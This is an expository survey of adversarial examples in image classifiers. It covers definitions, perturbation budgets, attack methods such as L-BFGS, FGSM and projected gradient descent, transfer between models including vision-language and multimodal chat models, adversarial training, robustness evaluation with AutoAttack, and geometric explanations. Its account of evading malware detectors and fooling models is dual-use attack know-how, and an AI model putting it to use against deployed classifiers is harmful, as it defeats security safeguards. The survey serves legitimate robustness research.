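# Adversarial examples: why models misclassify points close to correctly classified data, and what this shows about reliability

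## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that a machine learning model misclassifies even though it is very close to one the model classifies correctly and has the same true label. In the best-known cases, a neural network that correctly names the object in a photograph will call it an ostrich after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave such inputs their name. It found that networks that scored well on photographs outside their training data misclassified inputs very close to practically every one of those photographs. The finding was awkward because deep networks had recently become the best available method for recognising images.

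Adversarial examples are of interest partly because attackers can search for them to defeat spam filters and malware detectors, but mostly because they raise a scientific question about what models learn. A high test score should mean that a model has learned something about its subject, but it is hard to say what a network has learned about buses if an invisible change to an image makes it classify a bus as a bird. Researchers still disagree about why these errors happen.

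### Images as points in a space

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called its parameters θ, to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the model gives the correct label y a low probability.

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Each picture is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, called the input space. If the colour values run from 0 to 1, all possible pictures fill a cube in that space. The classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each label. The decision boundary is the surface where the classifier's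 answer changes from one label to another.

A point picked at random from the cube almost always looks like coloured static. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural images lie on or near a surface of far lower dimension, called the data manifold. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of faces. Moving along the surface changes the expression or pose, while a straight pixel-by-pixel blend of two faces generally leaves the surface and produces noise or an implausible picture. Machine learning researchers use the word "manifold" loosely, and nobody has shown that photographs form a smooth surface in the mathematical sense. They may not even form a single surface. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) describes evidence from Brown and colleagues that common image collections fit a union of separate manifolds, roughly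 one per class, better than a single connected manifold.

The codimension is the dimension of the input space minus the dimension of the manifold, and for images it is very large. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class have roughly 10 to 20 dimensions, in an input space of 3,072. So a few directions from any photograph lead along the manifold to other plausible photographs (on-manifold directions), and thousands lead away from the manifold (off-manifold directions).

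### The two conditions and the budget

Salvatore and colleagues define an adversarial attack by two conditions. Take an input x with correct label y, and add a perturbation δ, a list of 3,072 small changes. The result is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The first condition requires a wrong answer, and the second keeps the change within the perturbation budget ε. ‖δ‖ₚ is a norm, a measure of the change's size, and most papers use one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list, and the L2 norm is straight-line distance. *VanillaBench* (2026) records that RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, ranks CIFAR-10 models at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and separately at an L2 budget of 0.5. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the L∞ budget is 4/255. Stored colour values have 256 levels, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value change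 by up to eight levels.

These budgets permit quite different changes. If every one of the 3,072 numbers moves by the full 8/255, the L2 length of the perturbation is about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows one colour value of one pixel to change by half its range, about sixteen times what the L∞ budget allows. A claim that a model is robust is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the norm and the budget, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, includes both in its definition of robustness. The permitted inputs form a ball around x (a small cube, for L∞), and x is safe if the decision boundary does not reach the ball.

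Neither condition involves the true label of the altered picture, so the budget has to be small enough that the label cannot change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that anyone who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn every image into uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the strictest argument for a small L∞ budget in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often keep only 8 bits per value and discard everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to differences below that level. The usual budget of 8/255 is well above that level and rests on a looser justification, that people usually do not notice changes of that size.

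### Three definitions that can disagree

Researchers have defined a successful adversarial example in different ways. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the literature by what each paper compares with the model's answer at the altered point x′. Here h is the model, c is the true labelling, and x is the original point. Under the prediction-change definition, x′ counts if h(x′) ≠ h(x), meaning only that the model's answer has changed. Under the corrupted-instance definition, x′ counts if h(x′) ≠ c(x), meaning the model's answer differs from the original point's true label. Under the error-region definition, x′ counts if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), meaning the model's answer is wrong for x′ itself.

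A toy model is enough to show how the three differ. Let the inputs be strings of three bits, and let the true label be 1 exactly when the first two bits are both 1. Suppose the model learned an unnecessary condition in training and outputs 1 only when all three bits are 1. A perturbation may flip at most one bit.

| Original → altered | True label | Model's answer | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
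|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 → 110 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 111 → 011 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 110 → 111 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | yes | no | no |
| 100 → 110 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | no | no | yes |

Only the 111 → 110 flip is what people usually mean by an adversarial example. When 111 becomes 011, the correct answer changes and the model's output changes to match it, yet two of the definitions count this as a successful attack. When 110 becomes 111, the perturbation corrects the model's mistake. When 100 becomes 110, the correct answer changes but the model's output stays the same, so it is now wrong.

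The definitions can give very different measures of robustness. Diochnos and colleagues calculated the average number of bit flips needed for rules that give the label 1 only if every bit on some list is 1. If the true rule uses 4 bits and the model's rule uses 20, changing the model's prediction takes about 10 flips on average, while pushing an input into the error region takes at most 5 on average, so the prediction-change definition makes the model look twice as robust as it is. A perfect model has no error region, so its error-region robustness is infinite, but it may count as fragile under the other two definitions because its predictions still change wherever the truth changes. The choice of definition matters for theory because some proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable use the prediction-change definition and cover perfect classifiers, while others use the error region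 and cover only imperfect ones. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) still gives each definition its own measure of robustness.

The three definitions agree if the model classifies the original input correctly and the small change doesn't alter its true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, observe that both assumptions hold approximately for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, so the definitions nearly coincide in practice. An adversarial example in the ordinary sense meets all three, because it is close to a correctly classified input and has the same true label.

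### The search for the smallest change

Random changes within the usual budgets almost never produce an adversarial example, so one has to search for it. Szegedy and colleagues posed the search as an optimisation problem. They chose an image x and a wrong label l, then looked for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that the model assigns l to x + r and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) calls an attack like this targeted, because it aims at one particular label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

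Solving the problem exactly is hard, so they replaced it with an easier one. They minimised

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, while keeping the pixels in range. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two terms: a large c holds the change small, and a small c lets the image move further towards the label l. They searched over values of c for a solution that carried the label. For a convex loss this would give the true minimum. Neural networks are not convex, so the perturbations they found may be larger than the smallest ones that exist, and their measured distortions can only overstate how much change is necessary.

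"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tested randomly chosen examples on AlexNet, then a leading network for ImageNet photographs. The pictures shown in the paper were altered so that AlexNet classified them as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, was 0.006508. On a scale of 256 levels, this means the typical value moved by less than two. The paper reports finding an adversarial example for every sample on every network studied.

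The researchers trained six models on MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and measured the average distortion that reduced each model's accuracy on the training images to zero. They also tested each model on the same images with random Gaussian noise added. "Weight decay" in the table is a penalty on large weights that keeps a model simple.

| Model | Error on test images | Distortion at which every training image fails | Error on training images under random noise of 0.3 |
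|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 15.6% |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 11.3% |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 5% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 3.1% |

The network with two layers of 100 units misclassifies every image at an adversarial distortion of 0.058, but only one image in twenty under random noise five times as large. Szegedy and colleagues also tested random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable to a person, and accuracy was still 51%. The failures therefore depend almost entirely on the direction of the change rather than its size. The table is also evidence against depth as the cause, since the plain linear models fail in the same way. The linear model that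 required the largest distortion before it failed had an error rate of 20% on ordinary digits.

Szegedy and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the network. For each of AlexNet's eight layers, they computed an upper limit on how much the layer can magnify a small change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. A small product would have ruled out nearby adversarial examples. They acknowledged that a large one doesn't prove such examples exist, because the layers may never reach their limits together.

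### Transfer between models

An adversarial example transfers when it was made for one model but also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues gave examples made for one model to others, and found transfer both across architectures and across training sets. This suggests that the perturbations that fool a network do not depend entirely on accidents of its training, such as the random initial weights.

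Adversarial examples transferred between architectures, but at uneven rates. Examples made for the network with layers of 200 units fooled the one with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while random noise of greater size fooled it 0% of the time. Examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Examples made for the weakly penalised linear model fooled the two deep networks only 2% and 3.9% of the time, while those made for the heavily penalised linear model, which had a larger distortion of 0.14, fooled the same networks 47% to 48% of the time. Some of the other error rates overstate transfer. For example, an error rate of 22.7% on the heavily penalised linear model is not evidence of transfer, because that model already misclassifies 21.2% of the unaltered images.

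For the second test, they split the 60,000 training digits into two halves with no image in common. They trained two networks with different architectures on one half, and a third network, with the same architecture as the first, on the other half. The second and third networks each had an error of about 2% on unaltered test digits. Minimal adversarial examples for the first network raised the error to 26.2% for the second and 5.9% for the third. When they stretched the same perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, these errors rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size left errors below 3%. A minimal perturbation only just crosses the first network's decision boundary, so it often fails to cross another network's. A slightly longer one in the same direction is more likely to cross both. Two networks trained on entirely different images evidently make related errors, so overfitting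 to one particular sample cannot fully explain adversarial examples.

Adversarial examples still transfer only partially between current models. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tests attacks on models that match pictures with text. Examples made for one version of CLIP, a widely used such model, succeed about 84% of the time on another version. On ALBEF, a differently trained model, they succeed only 32% of the time when the task is finding text for an image and 50% when it is finding an image for text. Even when examples made for one model fool a second, examples made for the second may not fool the first. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that transfer between chat models that accept images depends mostly on the component that encodes the image. Examples transfer readily between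 encoders of the same family but not between different families, even when the language model is identical.

### The suggestion of rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues asked why ordinary test sets contain no adversarial examples if these lie close to nearly every image. They suggested, as a possible explanation, that adversarial examples form low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image hardly ever finds. They compared these points to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line but have a total length of zero. They said they did not know how common the pockets were.

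The comparison with the rational numbers cannot be literally right for a neural network. The network's scores vary continuously with the input, so if it gives a wrong label the highest score at some point, it does the same throughout a small ball around that point. The wrongly labelled set therefore has nonzero volume, while the rationals have none. Adversarial examples could still lie in small, scattered pockets, which experiments can check. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected that idea within about a year, arguing that adversarial examples fill broad, continuous regions.

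### From evasion attacks to projected gradient descent

Computer security researchers had found the same phenomenon independently. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) considered an adversary who wants a malicious file to pass as harmless. They set a maximum distance from the original file and used gradient descent to lower the classifier's score, moving the point back to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step went past the limit. On MNIST they made a linear classifier mistake a "3" for a "7", with changes large enough to see. Their main case was malware in PDF files, which their classifiers detected from keyword counts. Because removing content can break a file, they only added keywords, and 5 to 10 were almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. An attacker who could not inspect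 the classifier did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 samples and designing attacks against it, which then transferred to the original.

The neural networks at first looked much harder to fool because their score was nearly flat around many malicious files, so the gradient gave the search no direction to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards regions with many legitimate files, the attack fooled the networks too. The researchers also remarked that training places few constraints on a classifier where there is no data, so its scores there are more or less arbitrary.

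Fixing the distance and following the gradient became the standard method. Mądry and colleagues popularized a form of it called projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, an attacker ascends the gradient to make the loss as large as possible within the budget. For an L∞ budget, the method works as follows.

1. Start from a random point inside the permitted cube around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For every colour value this tells whether an increase or a decrease would raise the loss.
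3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: if a value has gone beyond the budget, set it back to the limit, and keep all values within the range of a valid image.
5. Repeat from the second step.

As a formula, with Π for the projection,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples made in seven steps, each changing a colour value by 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, with a limit of 8 on the total change. A value of 100 could therefore end anywhere between 92 and 108. Seven steps in one direction would take it to 114, but the attack projects it back to the limit of 108. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues applies the same idea in a single step as large as the limit.

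This climb may not find the worst point in the cube, because the loss has many separate peaks. To see how much that matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The peaks were far apart, and the directions to them from the image were nearly at right angles to each other, but the loss was almost the same at each peak. Along a straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point. A single cube thus seems to hold many different adversarial examples for an ordinary network, which fits poorly with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, scattered pockets.

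### Adversarial training, and how to measure robustness

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. High robust accuracy is much harder to achieve because the model must be right on a continuum of points around each test image, most of which no camera would ever produce.

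Adversarial training aims at robust accuracy directly. Mądry and colleagues write its objective as

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the perturbation of each training image that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on those perturbed images with their correct labels. In practice the two alternate. PGD perturbs a batch of images, a training step updates the parameters to reduce the loss on them, and PGD then computes the next batch's perturbations against the updated model.

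Adversarial training goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, who mixed a changing pool of adversarial examples into the training of a small MNIST network. Goodfellow and colleagues made this fast with their one-step attack and cut a network's error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger perturbation budgets, networks trained this way resisted the attack's narrow set of perturbations but still failed under projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack. Training against PGD worked better but lowered standard accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design trained normally. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

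The last three figures are for the same network and differ only because the attack improved. Nobody can check every point in the cube, so researchers run strong attacks and count an image as robust if all of them fail. These attacks may still miss an adversarial example. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can lower it but not raise it.

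A model's reported robust accuracy can be much too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the nearest point across the boundary, and one uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. For all but one of the 49 published models they tested, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, but another defence fell from 31.4% to zero.

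Overestimates of robustness often had the same cause that had misled Biggio's group for a while. When a network is so confident that the probability of the correct label rounds to 1, the gradient of the usual loss becomes exactly zero in computer arithmetic, so it gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. On one such model, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, and PGD began to work. With the usual loss, even their improved PGD left that model with 79.67% accuracy, while their full package of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) links such overestimates to the fact that PGD maximises a smooth surrogate for the error instead of the error itself.

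AutoAttack is now the usual test of robustness, and RobustBench uses it to score models, but the result still depends on how many steps and attacks are run. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses 40 steps instead of the default 100 and omits one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its robust accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's answer. Croce and Hein give both bounds for one MNIST model with an L∞ budget of 0.3. The proof covers 93.32% of the test digits and AutoAttack fails on 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between these figures. When they wrote, provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets, and only the upper bound was available for most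 of the models they tested.

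## How high dimension brings errors close

Several explanations of adversarial examples rely on how differently distances behave in thousands of dimensions than in a drawing on paper. The simplest needs only a linear model, while the most ambitious are theorems that every classifier has adversarial examples on certain kinds of data.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start with a linear classifier for two classes. It multiplies each of the n input values by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and chooses a class by the sign of the resulting score, w·x + b. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no value may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from moving every value by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where its weight is negative. Then δ = ε·sign(w), and the total shift is

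w·δ = ε·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n,

where m is the average absolute weight. The budget ε stays the same however many values the input has, but the shift grows in proportion to n.

For a CIFAR-10 image, n = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, so the shift is about 96m. If every value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel. When all the weights have the same size m, this random shift averages zero and has a standard deviation of ε·m·√n, or about 1.7m. Both perturbations have the same L∞ size and the same L2 length, but the chosen one moves the score √n, or about 55, times as far as a typical random one. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

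Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. Engineers prefer components that behave almost linearly because networks built from them are easier to train. One example is the rectified linear unit, which passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

### The fast gradient sign method

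If a network is nearly linear around an image, the gradient of its loss plays the part of the weights, and the most damaging perturbation is approximately

δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient computation per image.

| Model | Data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
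| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 (preprocessed) | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. The budgets are large by later standards, and a change of 0.25 per pixel is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended a change of that size by arguing that MNIST pixels mean little more than "ink" or "no ink", and that people still read the altered digits easily. On ImageNet, a far smaller change of 0.007 per value, about one step of an 8-bit image, was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, classified a photograph.

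The method finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. A logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% at ε = 0.25.

The main evidence that networks are "too linear" was that an attack using one easily computed step succeeded. This suggests linearity, but it establishes only that the gradient at an image still points in a harmful direction some distance away, which can also be true of quite curved functions. A control experiment supports the arithmetic more directly. If random noise barely moves the score, then training on random noise should give a network almost no protection against adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and the attack still fooled them 86.2% of the time. With noise drawn evenly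 from the whole range between −ε and ε, it fooled them 90.4% of the time. Training on the attack's own perturbations had reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, rejected the central step of this argument. They pointed out that the shift w·δ grows with n, but so does the score w·x, provided the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. The important quantity is the ratio of the two, which stays constant.

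They tested the point by enlarging images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the dimension by about 51. A linear support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, had an error of 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits took perturbations with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra dimensions had not made the classifier easier to fool.

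A little algebra helps in judging this. The smallest L∞ perturbation that brings a linear classifier to its decision boundary has size

|w·x + b| / (m·n).

If the products wᵢxᵢ had random signs, the numerator would grow only like √n, and a larger n would bring the boundary closer. In an enlarged digit, each new pixel repeats the evidence of its neighbours, so the numerator grows like n and the boundary stays at the same distance. Tanay and Griffin are therefore right that high dimension alone is not enough. Their objection does not affect the comparison with random noise. With weights of equal size, a chosen perturbation is still 28 times as effective as a random one on the small digits and 200 times as effective on the large ones.

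They also constructed two classes of image on which a linear model has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 × 100 pixels. In both classes the left half is random noise, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. Moving an image to the decision boundary requires changing every pixel on the right by 0.5, which turns that half grey, and a person would then be unsure of the class too. This is a fair counterexample to the claim that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is sufficient to produce adversarial examples. It is also artificial, because all 5,000 pixels on the right carry the same information, and real classes rarely differ so plainly.

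Tanay and Griffin's remaining objection concerns what the perturbations look like. For linear models on MNIST, the change is visible and resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, so the model relies on roughly the right pattern. For GoogLeNet, the change is invisible and looks like noise. The linear explanation treats both as one effect, so it cannot explain why a much smaller change is enough to fool GoogLeNet. This seems the most damaging of the three points. The linear explanation accounts for why direction matters so much more than size, but not for why a deep network's score is so small compared with its sensitivity, or in geometric terms, why the decision boundary runs so close to the data. They propose that the boundary can tilt until it lies almost along the data.

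### Why large sets are close to everything

Other researchers made no assumption about the model and looked only at the geometry of the inputs. They relied mainly on a fact called concentration of measure.

Take the surface of a ball of radius 1 and mark one hemisphere. In three dimensions, the hemisphere and all points within 0.1 of it make up 55% of the surface. In n dimensions, according to a bound that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use, the hemisphere and all points within ε of it make up at least

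1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the surface. For n = 500 this gives at least 94% at a distance of 0.1 and more than 99.99% at 0.2. The reason is that the squares of a point's 500 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045. Almost every point therefore lies within a short step of the equator, and this holds for every equator one could draw.

The isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, which Paul Lévy first proved, states that if a set covers at least half the surface, the points within ε of it cover at least as much area as the points within ε of a hemisphere, whatever the set's shape. In high dimension, this helps an adversary, because if the inputs that a classifier gets wrong form a set of reasonable size, nearly all other inputs must be close to that set.

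### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as "Adversarial Spheres", tests this on a task with no ambiguity. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on. Any boundary that lies between the two spheres classifies every point correctly.

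The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and saw no errors. Next they searched for errors by running projected gradient descent from random starting points, pulling each step back to the sphere so that the true label could not change. The search found errors, and on the inner sphere the average distance to the nearest one found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the researchers repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

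Their theorem relates the two measurements. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a model misclassifies. The average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is then at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The misclassified set that keeps furthest from everything else is a single cap around a pole. In 500 dimensions, though, a cap holding just 1% of the surface reaches down to a height of about 0.10 above the equator, where nearly all the other points are. So no model with a 1% error rate can have an average distance above roughly 0.10. Doubling that distance requires cutting the error rate to about one in 600,000.

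Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, on training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. They measured each network repeatedly during training, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances were close to the theoretical maximum. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters did about as well as a much simpler one. On this task the networks' boundaries had no special defect, and their adversarial examples followed from the few errors they made.

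The simpler design shows where those few errors come from. It squares its hidden values, and after a rotation of the input its decision boundary is the set of points where α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1. The network is perfect exactly when every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. It met this condition when trained on unlimited data. With a million training points, 325 of the 500 α values were outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, because the mistakes in different directions average out on a typical point. An adversary gets around this averaging by moving the point towards a direction where α is wrong. Gilmer and colleagues also started the network from a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, because the training objective depends mainly on confidence at typical points and hardly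 at all on the worst ones.

Gilmer and colleagues checked how far the result for spheres carries over to MNIST. They constructed a region that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. They also trained an ordinary convolutional network, which had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance to the nearest error of only 1.3. No theorem based on the error rate alone can therefore explain how close the errors are on MNIST, since a model could have a similar error rate with errors about five times as far away.

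### Theorems for any classifier

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument from spheres to all concentrated spaces. When a set holding at least half the probability is expanded to include every point within distance b, some probability may remain outside it. The concentration function α(b) is the largest share that can remain outside for any such set. A space is concentrated if α(b) falls quickly as b grows.

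The proof first shows that if a classifier's error region has probability μ larger than α(b₁), then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. Otherwise, the inputs further than b₁ from every error would hold at least half the probability, so all but α(b₁) of the space would lie within b₁ of them. The error region is too large to fit into what remains, so some error would lie within b₁ of one of those inputs, a contradiction. The second step applies the same bound to the inputs within b₁ of an error. Because they make up more than half the space, all but α(b₂) of the space lies within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

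One example is a product distribution, in which every coordinate varies independently. Distance here is the number of coordinates changed. With 3,072 coordinates and an error rate of 1%, the bound that Mahloujifar and colleagues quote implies that changing about 170 coordinates, or 5.5% of the total, is enough to turn 99% of inputs into errors. With a million coordinates, changing about 0.3% is enough. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that polynomial-time attacks exist for such distributions as long as the initial error rate is not negligible. These results assume independent coordinates, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. The theorem also uses the error-region definition, so it does not apply to a perfect classifier.

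Shafahi and colleagues removed this last limitation. They consider images as points in a cube with values from 0 to 1 and let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere, where U = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over the entire cube. If the classifier assigns that class no more than half of the cube, then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within L2 distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

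1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give this form after correcting a misprint. The result applies to perfect classifiers because it counts any nearby point with a different label.

The result depends on U. For an evenly spread class (U = 1), at least 99.3% of members are within a distance of 1 of another label, which is a short distance in CIFAR-10's cube, whose diagonal is 55. But if U is above 145, the formula gives a negative number at that distance, which is uninformative. A class can have a U of 145 or less only if it fills at least 1/145 of the cube, and almost all the images in the cube look like coloured static. For the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, the formula is uninformative even when U = 1.

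Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, chose an assumption closer to real pictures. They suppose that a generative model produces each image: it draws d random numbers from a normal distribution and a smooth function g turns them into a picture. Smooth means that a small change in the d numbers causes only a limited change in the picture, at most L times as large. If no class makes up more than half of the images, then for every classifier the share of images whose label changes within distance η is at least

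1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83%. After a suitable rescaling, the typical length of an image is about √d, so a distance of 2L is relatively small when d is large and g is smooth. The same reasoning partly explains transfer, because two classifiers that rarely disagree on natural images must share many of their adversarial perturbations.

Fawzi and colleagues computed their limit for generated images resembling CIFAR-10, with d = 100. It implies that, for any classifier, at least a quarter of the images change label under a perturbation no longer than 10% of the image's length. Perturbations of about 0.02% were enough to change that share of labels for an ordinary Wide ResNet, a standard network design, and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The theorem would therefore allow classifiers some 500 times more robust than the ordinary network, so most of that network's weakness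 must have some other source.

They also concluded that if human vision withstands small perturbations, then no smooth model with a very large d can correctly describe natural images, since otherwise people would be just as easy to fool.

### Errors in random noise

Theorems about natural images are hard to prove because nobody can write down the images' distribution. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoided this problem by studying one photograph at a time with random noise added. Because they chose the noise, they knew the exact distribution of the noisy copies.

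Suppose the decision boundary near the photograph is flat and lies at a distance d. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. The noisy copy crosses the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), which rearranges to

d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is about 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise, σ√n, grows with the number of dimensions n, but n does not appear in the formula for the distance to the boundary. In three dimensions the noise has a typical length of 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary, but for a CIFAR-10 image it is about 5.5. A model that classifies 99% of very noisy images correctly can therefore have an error more than twenty times closer to the original than the noisy images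 are. The same factor of √n separates a chosen perturbation from a random one in the linear explanation.

Ford and colleagues checked whether real networks behave this way. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, and compared its distance with the formula's prediction. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell near the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than they would be if the boundary were flat. Individual images can also have errors closer than the formula predicts. For one ImageNet photograph, the formula predicted an error of a particular class at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could target any wrong label succeeded at 0.024.

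They also show that for any model, even one without a flat boundary, if a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this maximum, and the five networks they tested came close to it. At σ = 0.1, the error rate in noise would have to be below about three in ten million for half of the noisy copies to be more than 0.5 away from any error.

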